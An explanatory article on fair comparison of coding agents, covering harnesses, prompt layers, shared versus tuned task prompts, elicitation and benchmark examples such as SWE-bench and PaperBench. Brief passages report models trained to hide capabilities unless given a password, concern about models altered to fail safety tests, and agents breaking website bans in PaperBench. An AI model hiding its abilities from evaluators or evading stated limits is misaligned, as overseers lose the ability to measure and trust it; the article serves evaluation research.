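# Comparing coding agents fairly: one shared prompt or a prompt tuned for each

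## What a coding agent is and which prompts it receives

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a program built around it. By itself, the model takes in text and returns text. The program gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, and sends back the results, so that the model can search a codebase, edit files and run tests until the job is done. This program is usually called the harness, though many papers say "scaffold". For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, calls it the harness and Claude the model inside it.

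A comparison of coding agents therefore scores configurations rather than bare models. A configuration is one model with fixed weights, run in one harness with one set of prompts and settings. The person running the comparison writes at least the task prompt, which states the job, and must decide whether to give every configuration the same one or fit one to each. The effect of that choice depends largely on how much of the model's input the task prompt makes up, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

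### One task, from prompt to verdict

Django is a Python framework for building websites. In September 2019 its developers had a small bug to fix in the login form. The username box still had a maximum length on the server, but the web page sent to the browser left it out. The bug later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a page in the manual for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, includes the task's record as a sample.

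To run the task, an evaluator starts a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) that holds the Django code from before the fix. The evaluator then gives the harness the text of the bug report as the task prompt. EvalScope specifies that the agent gets the problem description but no list of the files to change.

The harness now adds its own system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a description of each tool the model may use. It puts these before the task prompt and sends everything to the model in one request. The model's reply contains a tool call, which for this bug might be a search for the name of the login form's class. The harness runs the search inside the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The next tool calls might open the file that defines the form, then change a line, then run the form's tests. The model keeps no memory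 between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time.

The loop that runs a coding agent can be very simple. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose entire loop takes 18 lines of Python. The loop gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool, records the output, and repeats.

Harnesses differ in how the loop ends. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, it ends when the model sends a reply with no tool call. Ark has a "finish" action, and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, the model prints an agreed marker. Evaluators usually set a limit as well, because an agent can otherwise run for a long time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models through three harnesses and allowed 300 steps (calls to the model) per attempt.

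When the agent stops, the benchmark runs its tests on the code the agent left. For the Django bug, a new line in the test file checks that the username box has a length limit of 254. If the tests pass, the agent passes the task. It gets no credit for a clear explanation of the fix or for a fix that is nearly right.

### The layers of text and who controls them

By the time the model writes its first command it has received up to four kinds of text, and they come from different people.

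| Layer | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on how to work, sent with every call | The harness's developers; some harnesses let the user add to it or replace it |
| Tool descriptions | The name, purpose and inputs of each tool | The harness's developers; users can often remove or add tools |
| Repository instruction file | Build commands, conventions and quirks of one codebase | Whoever maintains the codebase |
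| Task prompt | The job to be done | The person running the comparison |

Developers arrive at a system prompt by trial and error. The first version of Ark's had 13 lines. Then Valente noticed that the model sometimes wrote changes to files it had never opened, so he added a rule that it must read a file before modifying it. The prompt grew to 33 lines, longer than the loop itself. Commercial harnesses' prompts have presumably been revised many more times, using whichever models their developers had available. If so, these prompts have already been tuned considerably before any comparison starts, and the tuning may have helped some models more than others.

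Repository instruction files are plain text files with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and they can make a comparison unfair without anyone noticing. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md by default and uses AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md. OpenCode, an open-source harness, does the reverse, according to its *Rules* page. If a codebase contains both files, the two agents will therefore receive different instructions, even when the evaluator types the same words into each. Both harnesses also have a command that drafts an instruction file, so a person may not have written it.

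Harnesses also divide the layers differently. Claude Code sends the text of CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt, not as part of it. It also adds its own reminders during the task, for example when a file has changed on disk since the model last read it. In mini-SWE-agent, the system prompt for SWE-bench tasks is a single sentence (plmsmile, 2026, *MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold*). The main instructions, such as the rule not to change test files, are in a template that the harness wraps around the bug report. One harness's system prompt can therefore serve the same purpose as another's template.

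When someone reports that all agents got "the same prompt", this usually means that they got the same task prompt but different system prompts and tool descriptions. Liu and Han measured the first request that each of three harnesses sent to the same model on 45 tasks, counting in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The bug report was identical across harnesses and averaged 554 tokens. The whole request came to about 17,100 tokens in Claude Code, 7,600 in OpenCode and 1,400 in mini-SWE-agent, so the shared text made up about 3%, 7% and 40% of it, respectively.

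An evaluator could also try to force the same system prompt on every harness, and Claude Code has a setting for this. But the tool descriptions would still differ because the tools do, and the evaluator would no longer be testing the products that people use.

### Three harnesses that differ widely

Those three harnesses come up again and again in the research, and they span most of the range.

The smallest is mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench. Its core is about a hundred lines of Python. The model's only tool is the bash command line, which it uses for everything, including searching and editing. mini-swe-agent's *Mini SWE Agent* page explains that each command runs independently, so changing directory in one step doesn't affect the next. Every step is added to the conversation. The harness shortens very long command outputs but never condenses the conversation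 itself. If the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, the attempt ends. Because the harness adds so little between the model and the shell, the SWE-bench team uses it for a leaderboard meant to compare models alone.

Claude Code is a full commercial product. Besides a shell, it has typed tools for reading, editing and writing files. To edit a file, for example, the model fills in named fields (which file, what text to replace) and the harness makes the change. It also has tools for web search and for starting subagents, which work on part of a job in a separate conversation. The system prompt and tool descriptions total about 16,600 tokens. When the conversation nears the context limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

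Like Claude Code, OpenCode has typed file tools, a long system prompt and automatic compaction, but its code is open and it is built to work with models from many companies. To support them, it picks its system prompt by matching the model's name against a set of patterns, as Liu and Han note, and it also varies the tools. According to OpenCode's *Tools* page, supported GPT models get a tool called "patch", which applies several changes at once, while other models get "edit" and "write" instead. Two models running in the same version of OpenCode may therefore have different instructions and different tools.

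Compaction matters especially for the task prompt. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code rereads from disk after each compaction. OpenCode also summarises the whole conversation and by default keeps about the last 15,000 tokens word for word, according to its *Compaction* page. Late in a long task, the model may therefore receive only a paraphrase of a carefully worded task prompt. In mini-SWE-agent, the original wording stays in place throughout the attempt.

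### What the benchmarks set and how they score it

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks like the Django one, each built from a real problem report on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the fix that the project's developers made. Human annotators reviewed the larger, original SWE-bench collection in a collaboration with OpenAI, and the SWE-bench team kept tasks with a clear description, correct tests and enough information to be solvable.

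The agent has to change the project's code to fix the problem. The tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it must now pass. The tests that passed both before and after that fix must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The agent passes a task only if all of these tests pass. An agent that runs out of steps or time is normally scored on the code as it stands at that point. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed, so on the full set each passed task adds 0.2 percentage points.

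The tasks come from public sources, so an agent with internet access could look up the correct fix. To prevent this, Liu and Han cut off their agents' network access except to the model and a local store of software packages.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Its tasks are jobs that someone might do at a command line, such as compiling an old program, configuring a server or recovering damaged data. Each comes with a written instruction, a container to work in and a set of tests. A task need not involve repairing an existing codebase. The tests check the state in which the agent leaves the container, such as whether a file exists with the right contents or a service responds correctly. The score is again a pass rate.

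Both benchmarks supply the description of the job, and an evaluator who rewrote it would be setting a different task. The evaluator can freely choose the text around that description, such as instructions on how to approach the work, what to check before stopping, and which files to leave alone. The debate over whether to share or tune a task prompt on these benchmarks is about this surrounding text.

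### The two policies

In a shared-prompt comparison, every configuration gets the same task prompt, word for word. This takes little effort and anyone can check that it was done, but the wording may suit some agents better than others. For example, advice to make small changes with the edit tool fits Claude Code, but mini-SWE-agent has no such tool, and OpenCode does not offer it to the GPT models that get "patch". An evaluator would probably catch a mismatch this obvious. The effect of a reminder to run the tests before finishing is harder to judge. It adds nothing if an agent's system prompt already contains the same instruction, but it could make a real difference if the system prompt does not, which may change which agent scores higher.

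Per-configuration tuning means searching for the prompt that works best for each configuration before scoring it. This shows how each agent would perform for someone who has learned how to use it, but the score also depends on the work of whoever did the tuning. If a company spends three weeks on the prompt for its own agent and an afternoon on a competitor's, the gap between their scores may come only from the difference in hours. Equal hours would not fully solve this problem, because the same person may know one agent much better than the other. And if the tuner can see the tasks that decide the final score, the winning prompt may just be the one with the best hints for those tasks.

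## Choosing what the comparison should measure

Neither policy is fairer in every case, because people compare coding agents to find out different things. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are running an evaluation before choosing anything else. All outputs should be scored the same way whatever the purpose, but how far to standardise the prompts depends on what the evaluators want to learn. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, also starts with the objective.

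In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that someone is trying to estimate. Two estimands can sound similar but need different methods. Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, reports that NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and that the two can differ. When comparing coding agents, the question "which agent is best" can refer to at least four estimands.

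### Four questions and who asks them

A researcher may want to know which model does best under fixed conditions. Suppose a lab has trained a model by a new method and wants to learn whether the method helped. Any other difference between the two setups would be a confound, because it could also explain the gap in scores. Both models should therefore run in the same harness with the same prompt. The mini-SWE-agent leaderboard works this way. SWE-bench explains that the organisers only make general fixes and clarify the prompt, and do not tune the setup to raise scores. The result holds for that harness and prompt, and a model that would do better with other tools gets no credit for it.

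A company choosing between Claude Code and a rival needs to know which product does best as shipped, because it will get the model and the harness together. It doesn't need to know how much each contributes. Each product should keep its own system prompt, tools and default settings, and the task prompt should resemble what the company's developers would type, which may be shorter and vaguer than a benchmark's. Scores for the models alone are not enough. A model developer's own product also may not get more out of its model than another harness would. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex outperformed METR's own harnesses when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

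A team building an application wants to know which configuration does best after tuning. For example, a team that plans to have an agent repair failed software builds every night will use the same prompt thousands of times and will tune it before launch, so a score with an untuned prompt describes a system the team will never run. A better test would give each candidate as much tuning as the team could realistically do, then compare the candidates on tasks held out from tuning.

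A safety evaluator wants to know the most a model could do. If the evaluator worries that criminals could use the model to break into computer networks, a low score with an ordinary prompt is weak evidence of safety, because a criminal might work on the prompt for months. The evaluator therefore tries hard to raise the score, and usually compares it with a danger threshold rather than with other models' scores.

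An organisation can be in more than one of these positions. A large company might buy a finished product and then have its engineers spend weeks tuning the prompts. It should compare the products after tuning, even though it is a buyer.

### Scores, tuning gains and reversals

To state the differences exactly, let S(m,h,p) be the pass rate of model m in harness h with task prompt p, averaged over enough reruns that chance no longer matters. Let p0 be the shared prompt, and let p(b) be the prompt someone finds for one configuration with tuning budget b, measured in trials, tokens, money or working hours.

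| Who asks | What to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | S(m,h,p0) for each model | Harness and prompt |
| Buyer | S(m,h,p0) for each product, with its own model and harness | Prompt |
| Application team | S(m,h,p(b)) for each candidate | Tuning budget |
| Safety evaluator | The highest S(m,h,p) over all harnesses and prompts | Only the model |

The tuning gain is the difference that tuning makes to one configuration:

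g = S(m,h,p(b)) − S(m,h,p0)

Both scores must come from the same held-out tasks. Otherwise, the gain would include any improvement specific to the tasks used to tune the prompt.

Now take two configurations, A and B, and suppose that A leads by L percentage points under the shared prompt. Tuning adds g(A) to A's score and g(B) to B's, so A's lead becomes

L + g(A) − g(B)

B overtakes A only if this number is negative, which means that

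g(B) − g(A) > L

B overtakes A only if B's gain exceeds A's gain by more than A's original lead.

Suppose agent A passes 62% of the tasks with the shared prompt and agent B passes 58%. Tuning the prompt for each agent adds 2 points to A's score and 9 to B's.

| Invented configuration | Shared prompt | Tuning gain | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 2 points | 64% |
| B | 58% | 9 points | 67% |

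B gained 7 points more than A, so the order reversed. If both had gained 9 points, A would still be ahead, by 71% to 67%.

Better prompts don't change the ranking of two agents if they raise both scores equally. If a clumsy shared prompt lowered both agents' scores by 20 points, it would badly understate what they can do but still rank them correctly. To discredit a shared-prompt ranking, critics need to show that better prompts would help the lower-ranked agent more, and by enough to make up the lead. Sometimes they show only that a better prompt raises the scores, which is not enough.

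An evaluator can use this condition before tuning any prompts. If A leads by 25 points and gains on similar tasks have never come near that, tuning will probably not change the winner, but it easily could if A leads by only 2. A gain can also be negative, since a prompt that does well on the tuning tasks may do worse on new ones. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning lowered some models' scores. If A lost 3 points in the invented example while B gained 9, B would make up 12 points.

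The winner can also depend on the tuning budget. Perhaps B needed two weeks of tuning to gain its 9 points and gained only 3 on the first day, while A gained its full 2 points that day. After one day, A would still have led by 64% to 61%. A claim that B is best after tuning is therefore incomplete without the budget. Budgets that are equal in hours may also differ in money or number of trials.

### The arguments for tuning and for standardising

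Sadjoli and colleagues at SAP and Stanford distinguish model-centric from application-centric evaluation. A model-centric evaluation treats the model as an interface that should work with any prompt, so every model gets the same one. An application-centric evaluation optimises the prompt too, because it aims for the best performance from the whole system. Their formulas for the two scores correspond to S(m,h,p0) and S(m,h,p(b)), except that they have no harness term, because their tests did not involve agents.

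They favour tuning the prompt for each model when choosing one for an application. Tuning often changed the ranking of models in their experiments, and companies commonly tune their prompts before using a model, so a comparison without tuning may pick the wrong one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that works badly with it.

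A shared prompt can still favor one model. Its writer probably tried it out on a particular model while drafting it, so that model may enter the comparison with a prompt that is effectively tuned for it.

The best argument against tuning a prompt for each agent is that the comparison then also measures the tuner's skill. The UK's AI Security Institute has a team working on how to get the best out of models, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the same institute, still describes the work as part science and part craft. Current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

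Careful tuning also takes a lot of engineering time, so it is likely to be uneven. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested 12 leading models for METR. OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got two to three engineer-weeks of development work, while the others got at most minor changes. At that rate, treating all 12 equally would have taken 24 to 36 engineer-weeks. If separate teams tune the prompts, differences in prompt quality also confound the comparison. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, makes the same point about harnesses when one team tests model A in its best harness and another tests model B in theirs.

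A shared prompt avoids most of this, and anyone can repeat the comparison by copying the text. A tuned comparison is harder to repeat because a second search may find a different prompt with a different score. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat their searches, so some of the changes in ranking they found may have been due to chance. Many developers also never tune a prompt. For them, a model that works well with any sensible instruction is more useful than one that needs exact wording, and a shared prompt comes close to testing for this.

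A team that is going to tune its prompt needs to know how well each agent performs after tuning. A shared-prompt score doesn't measure that, even though it takes little work to produce and is repeatable. The case for standardising seems stronger for a public leaderboard. Its readers may spend anywhere from no time to months on tuning, so no single tuned ranking would suit them all, and tuned rankings would have the companies competing partly on tuning.

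A reader who plans to tune can use the leaderboard to pick candidates, as long as they include agents close enough behind the leader for tuning to reverse the order. The reader should then run each candidate with both the shared prompt and its tuned prompt, because both scores are needed to calculate the gain from tuning and to tell whether the winner was already ahead.

### Elicitation and lower bounds

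Elicitation means trying to bring out what a trained model can do. Tuning the prompt is one way. UK AISI also lists giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, putting the model in a harness, and having several copies criticise one another's work. According to research it cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power.

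Elicitation does not have to aim for a model's maximum performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that the right level depends on what evaluators want to measure. It adds that elicitation matters even for measuring typical performance, where the results should match what the model would do in practice. A buyer's test should probably include only the effort that ordinary users would make.

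Safety evaluators usually try to elicit a model's best performance. METR (2024) gave several reasons for this in its elicitation guidelines. Someone might steal a model and train it further, or the developer's own employees might modify it. If a company releases a model widely, many users will try different prompts and tools, and an evaluator cannot put a firm limit on what the cleverest of them will achieve. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has altered the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes such tampering harder to hide.

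This is why safety evaluators treat a score from weak elicitation as a lower bound. If a model passes 40% of the tasks with a plain prompt, it can do at least that well, and it may do better with a setup nobody has tried. Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" because they put only limited effort into elicitation.

Many failures do come from the model's limits, so METR separated "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug in the harness cuts off part of the task instructions, or if the agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of its token budget left. These problems are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR proposed that evaluators repair spurious failures even during the final test,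 or count those runs as passes. Real failures should count if they remain after an honest effort to fix them on separate practice tasks.

METR described these guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. They make sense for estimating the most that one model could do. The same leniency would be risky in a comparison between agents, because an evaluator who forgave more of one agent's failures would raise that agent's score.

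The difference between weak and strong elicitation can be large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a simple harness with a bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in this harness. The best public harness they knew to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

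The 29 points are not a tuning gain as defined above and should not all be credited to better prompts, because the harness changed along with the prompt, and the model may have too. The best-scoring harnesses typically gave the model more tools and options or more computing power per task. They often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as different prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. The simple harness also provided some guidance, in a prompt with instructions to find the faulty files, fix the bug, write a new test and run the tests. The two scores may come from different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October 2024 version scored the 33%, while the June version passed 27% in the same harness, and Pimpale and colleagues do not specify which version reached 62.2%.

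Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts differed greatly between the two estimands. From the scores in their simple harness, they forecast that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. When they included the best public results, the date moved to around March 2026. For Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%. The researchers thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. If so, even the higher Cybench forecast may have been too low.

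Lower bounds are also a poor basis for ranking models by their maximum performance. In the same simple harness, o1 passed 34% of the tasks, about one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If both models had then received the kind of effort that raised Claude from 33% to 62%, and o1 had gained just two points less than Claude, the order would have reversed. An evaluator who knows only that one model can pass at least 34% and the other at least 33% cannot tell which has the higher limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, makes the strong general claim that a statement about what a model can do, without a description of the elicitation, is really just a statement about a testing configuration.

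Even the best prompt may leave some ability hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide certain capabilities unless the input contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task, only fine-tuning (training the model's weights further) revealed what the most resistant type of model could do. This shows that a thorough search for prompts can miss a coding ability the model has, though ordinary models may hide less, since the researchers designed these models to resist elicitation.

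A score can also overstate what a model could achieve on new tasks if the model saw the solutions during training, or if someone tuned its prompt on the same tasks that decide the score. Such a score is not a lower bound on the ability the evaluator cares about, and more elicitation does not prevent this problem.

For a safety evaluator, the more dangerous mistake is usually taking a low score as proof that a model is harmless. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. It concedes that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, and argues that AI development should halt where the justification is inadequate.

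## Giving every configuration the same prompt

Researchers comparing models and buyers comparing finished products usually want every agent tested with the same prompt. The evaluator has to write a prompt that every agent can follow and check that each agent got the same task, the same limits and a working connection to the benchmark, which is more work than copying one text into every agent.

### Writing, testing and freezing the prompt

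The evaluator first decides which layers of text to share. A comparison of models can share every layer, while a comparison of products shares only the task prompt and the conditions around it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared five harnesses in the second way. It fixed the task prompt, tasks, container, time limit, scoring and method of collecting each agent's changes. Each harness kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule.

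The simplest way to handle repository instruction files is to delete them from every container. If the agents need one, the evaluator should put the same content wherever each harness looks for it. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents move Java applications from one software framework to another, did this for one part of its evaluation. It pointed Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to the same migration guides through CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, respectively.

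Next comes the task prompt itself. It should state the goal, the constraints, where the result must be, how much time or money the agent has, and when to stop. For the Django bug described earlier, it might read:

> Fix the problem described in the report below. The code is in /testbed. Make your changes to the files there, and do not modify any test files. You have 60 minutes. Stop when the problem is fixed and the existing tests for the code you changed still pass. Nobody will be available to answer questions.

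This prompt names no tool and uses no vendor-specific syntax, such as a slash command or one product's way of tagging files. It gives a condition for stopping but leaves the method to the harness, since harnesses end their loops in different ways. The limit is in minutes because harnesses count steps differently. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues gave every attempt 3,600 seconds and used the number of turns only for diagnosis. A time limit still isn't perfectly fair, because the clock keeps running while the agent waits for a remote model. A slow server therefore leaves the agent less time to work.

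Evaluators can easily leave necessary details about the output out of the prompt. Pavuluri and colleagues examined why migrated applications failed to start properly and found that the most common configuration bug was an application listening on port 9080 while the tests tried port 8080. If the tests depend on a port, a file name or a web address, the prompt should include it.

Some constraints also need enforcement outside the prompt. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) barred agents from certain websites that held the answers, but still found ten violations in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

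The evaluator then pilots the draft on every configuration, using a few tasks, and reads the transcripts to find agents that have trouble carrying out the instructions. Low scores alone are no reason to change the draft. The pilot tasks must not count towards the final score. Zheng and colleagues offer an 80-task version of their 350-task benchmark, which costs about 23% as much to run, and recommend it for adjusting prompts, among other uses. But all 80 tasks are also in the full set, so anyone who adjusts a prompt on the small version and then reports the full score has developed the prompt on almost a quarter of the final tasks. It would be safer to report the score on the other 270.

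Before the pilot, the evaluator should write down what counts as a defect. METR's distinction between spurious and real failures is a good basis. A defect could be an instruction that some configuration can't follow, a sentence that two agents interpret differently, or a result in a form that the scoring program can't process. Bad reasoning and wrong fixes are not defects. Without a list, an evaluator will probably notice and repair whatever hurts the agent they know best. Every repair changes the shared prompt, so the evaluator has to repeat the pilot on all the configurations.

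After the last pilot, the evaluator freezes the text and publishes it. Others can confirm that they have the same version by checking its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026), which presents a method for cheaply testing whether a change improves a coding agent, goes further. It freezes the tasks, the number of repetitions, the scoring weights, the assumed prices and the random seeds before the first comparison, so nobody can adjust them after seeing which configuration is ahead.

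The published record should include the exact model that each agent called, because identical prompts don't guarantee that the rest of the setup was as intended. Pavuluri and colleagues list the model named in each agent's settings file and the model its script requested. For Gemini CLI, the settings file named Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the script requested a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Codex script didn't request a specific model, so Codex used the default for its installation and account. The prompt files alone don't show these details.

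### Five comparisons that share a prompt

SWE-bench's leaderboard for bare models, called Bash Only, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on the same 500 tasks, for what SWE-bench calls an "apples-to-apples" comparison. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) notes that the shared system prompt is important for fairness, but that the benchmark therefore doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts. The top four models in that update scored 76.8%, 75.8%, 75.8% and 75.6%, though developers have since released stronger ones. Only 1.2 points, or six tasks, separated first place from fourth, so the fourth model would have overtaken the first if prompt tuning had helped it solve more than six additional tasks beyond what tuning gained the first.

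The SWE-rebench team built its benchmark, which has regularly refreshed tasks, partly because it thought SWE-bench scores had become hard to compare. Teams submitted results with heavily engineered prompts, retries and elaborate harnesses, often tuned on part of SWE-bench itself. The SWE-rebench team therefore runs every evaluation itself, with one minimal harness, identical prompts and a context window of 128,000 tokens unless the model supports only a shorter one. The one exception is that each model gets the generation settings its developer recommends, such as how much randomness to use in choosing words.

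The SWE-rebench team concedes that tuning for a specific model, or a different harness, could raise that model's score, but it wants a reliable baseline in a common setting. A common setting can still help some models more than others. For models that write their commands as plain text, the SWE-rebench prompt includes advice to reproduce the bug before fixing it, a checklist to complete before submitting, and a long worked example about a program that prints prime numbers. The advice may help a less careful model a lot but adds little for one that would have reproduced the bug anyway, so the gap between their scores could be smaller than with a bare bug report. Because SWE-rebench publishes its prompts in full, readers can see how much help the models got.

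DeepSWE also runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. According to Conn, it has 113 original tasks, and each configuration attempts each task four times. The data he used covered 18 models, many at several levels of reasoning effort. Conn reports that DeepSWE's creators acknowledge a trade-off between standardising the harness and showing how models perform in the products people use. He advises developers to use such published results to choose tasks, then run those tasks in the harness they work with before comparing anything.

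The ScarfBench comparison is closer to what a buyer needs. Five agents ran in their own harnesses with their own models, and the prompt files were identical down to the byte. Pavuluri and colleagues tested two sets of instructions. The first was a single text file. The second was a short prompt with a folder of guides on migrating between the two frameworks in question. All five agents got the same material in both conditions. On the smaller applications, these were the shares of behavioural tests that the migrated programs passed:

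| Agent and model | Single prompt | Prompt with guides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 12% | 7% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 11% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 15% |

Claude Code went from first to last, and Gemini CLI from last to first. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the movement may be chance. The guides also contained information that the single prompt lacked, such as which dependencies in one framework correspond to which in the other, so the instructions differed in content as well as wording. On the five larger applications, Claude Code led with both sets of instructions. But on the smaller tasks, an evaluator who had tried only one set could have published a ranking of the agents that was nearly the reverse of the one from the other set, and truthfully reported that every agent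 got the same prompt. A ranking is more convincing if it holds when results are averaged over several wordings.

*ResearchGym* is more demanding, because its agents must try to improve on the results of published machine-learning research. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) argue that comparisons between harnesses mean little unless web access, budgets and prompts are identical, and they put considerable effort into creating what they call neutral conditions. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex each had $20 and 24 hours per task. On average, Claude Code reached 24% of the score of the original researchers' method, and Codex 62%.

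Much of the gap between these averages arises because Claude Code did not produce a valid result for the main measure on three of the five tasks, and each of these counted as zero. On one of the other two, it slightly outscored Codex. An evaluator would want to know whether Claude Code failed at the research or only at delivering the result in the required form. The second kind of failure might be a defect that a pilot could catch.

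The conditions were also less neutral for the benchmark's own agent, which ran on GPT-5. Garikaparthi and colleagues tuned its prompts and tools on three separate development tasks, more tuning than the commercial products got, but its standard runs had only $10 and 12 hours, half the products' budget. The smaller budget may not have mattered much, since giving the agent's best runs another $10 and 12 hours brought little improvement.

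### How the same words can treat agents differently

If the evaluator drafts the shared prompt by trying it out on one of the models being compared, that model has an advantage. In the pilot, it will follow every instruction smoothly while other agents have trouble with the same ones. The prompt may also contain warnings against errors that only this model makes. It would be better to draft with a model that isn't being compared, or to spend equal time on each model that is. It would also help to cut any rule that only one of the compared models needs.

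A shared task prompt can also contradict a harness's system prompt. If an evaluator added "Write a new test for your fix," a model in SWE-rebench would have to disobey one of the two prompts, because SWE-rebench's system prompt forbids adding tests to the repository. In the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues built, the sentence would be redundant because the instructions already included writing a test. The text version of SWE-rebench's prompt also allows only one command per reply, and a second one causes an error. A task prompt that encouraged agents to run several searches at once would produce errors in that harness and might save time in another.

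Signs of a clash include a type of error that appears in only one harness and a model that keeps switching between two ways of working. The evaluator can check for contradictions in advance by reading each system prompt. If a vendor does not publish its prompt, the evaluator may be able to record the first request that the harness sends, as Liu and Han did. Usually the best remedy is to drop the conflicting sentence from the task prompt. If that sentence protected the scoring, the evaluator can protect it another way, for example by restoring the original test files before scoring instead of relying on every agent to leave them alone.

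The required format for editing files can favour some models too. SWE-rebench's prompt describes two editing commands. One replaces a numbered range of lines and requires exact indentation. The other replaces one piece of text with another in the open file. A model trained mostly on a different format, such as a patch that makes several changes at once, has to learn these commands from the prompt. Developers seldom publish enough about training for outsiders to be sure which formats a model was trained on. But OpenCode gives GPT models a different editing tool from other models, which suggests that its developers have found a difference between them.

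A mismatch should show up as many failed edits in one configuration, followed by attempts to repair them. Evaluators can measure such failures. Garikaparthi and colleagues, for instance, found that an average of 85% of their agent's tool calls ran without an error. When comparing products, an evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving editing methods out of the task prompt, so each agent uses its own tools. When comparing models in one harness, someone has to choose a format, but the evaluator could also run each model with a second format and report the error rates for both. SWE-rebench already supports a second mode, in which the model sends its commands through a terminal tool, but this mode keeps the same two editing commands.

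### PaperBench and the agent that could not stop early

A stopping rule can also suit one model better than another. In PaperBench, changing the rule and the prompt together reversed the order of the two best models. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. An agent's score is the weighted share of detailed requirements that its work meets, and the papers' authors helped write those requirements.

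Starace and colleagues first ran each model in BasicAgent, a simple harness with a shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. The model could stop at any time within a 12-hour limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found that every model except Claude often stopped early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve.

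They then built a variant called IterativeAgent. It removed the model's ability to end the task early, and its prompts encouraged the model to work in small steps. They tested three models in it, with these results in *PaperBench*:

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |

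Both columns are shared-prompt comparisons, because all the models in a column had the same prompts, tools and time limit. Yet Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in one column and trailed it by 8.3 in the other. Each model's average came from three runs per paper in the main experiment, and the standard errors were all below one point, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the reversal.

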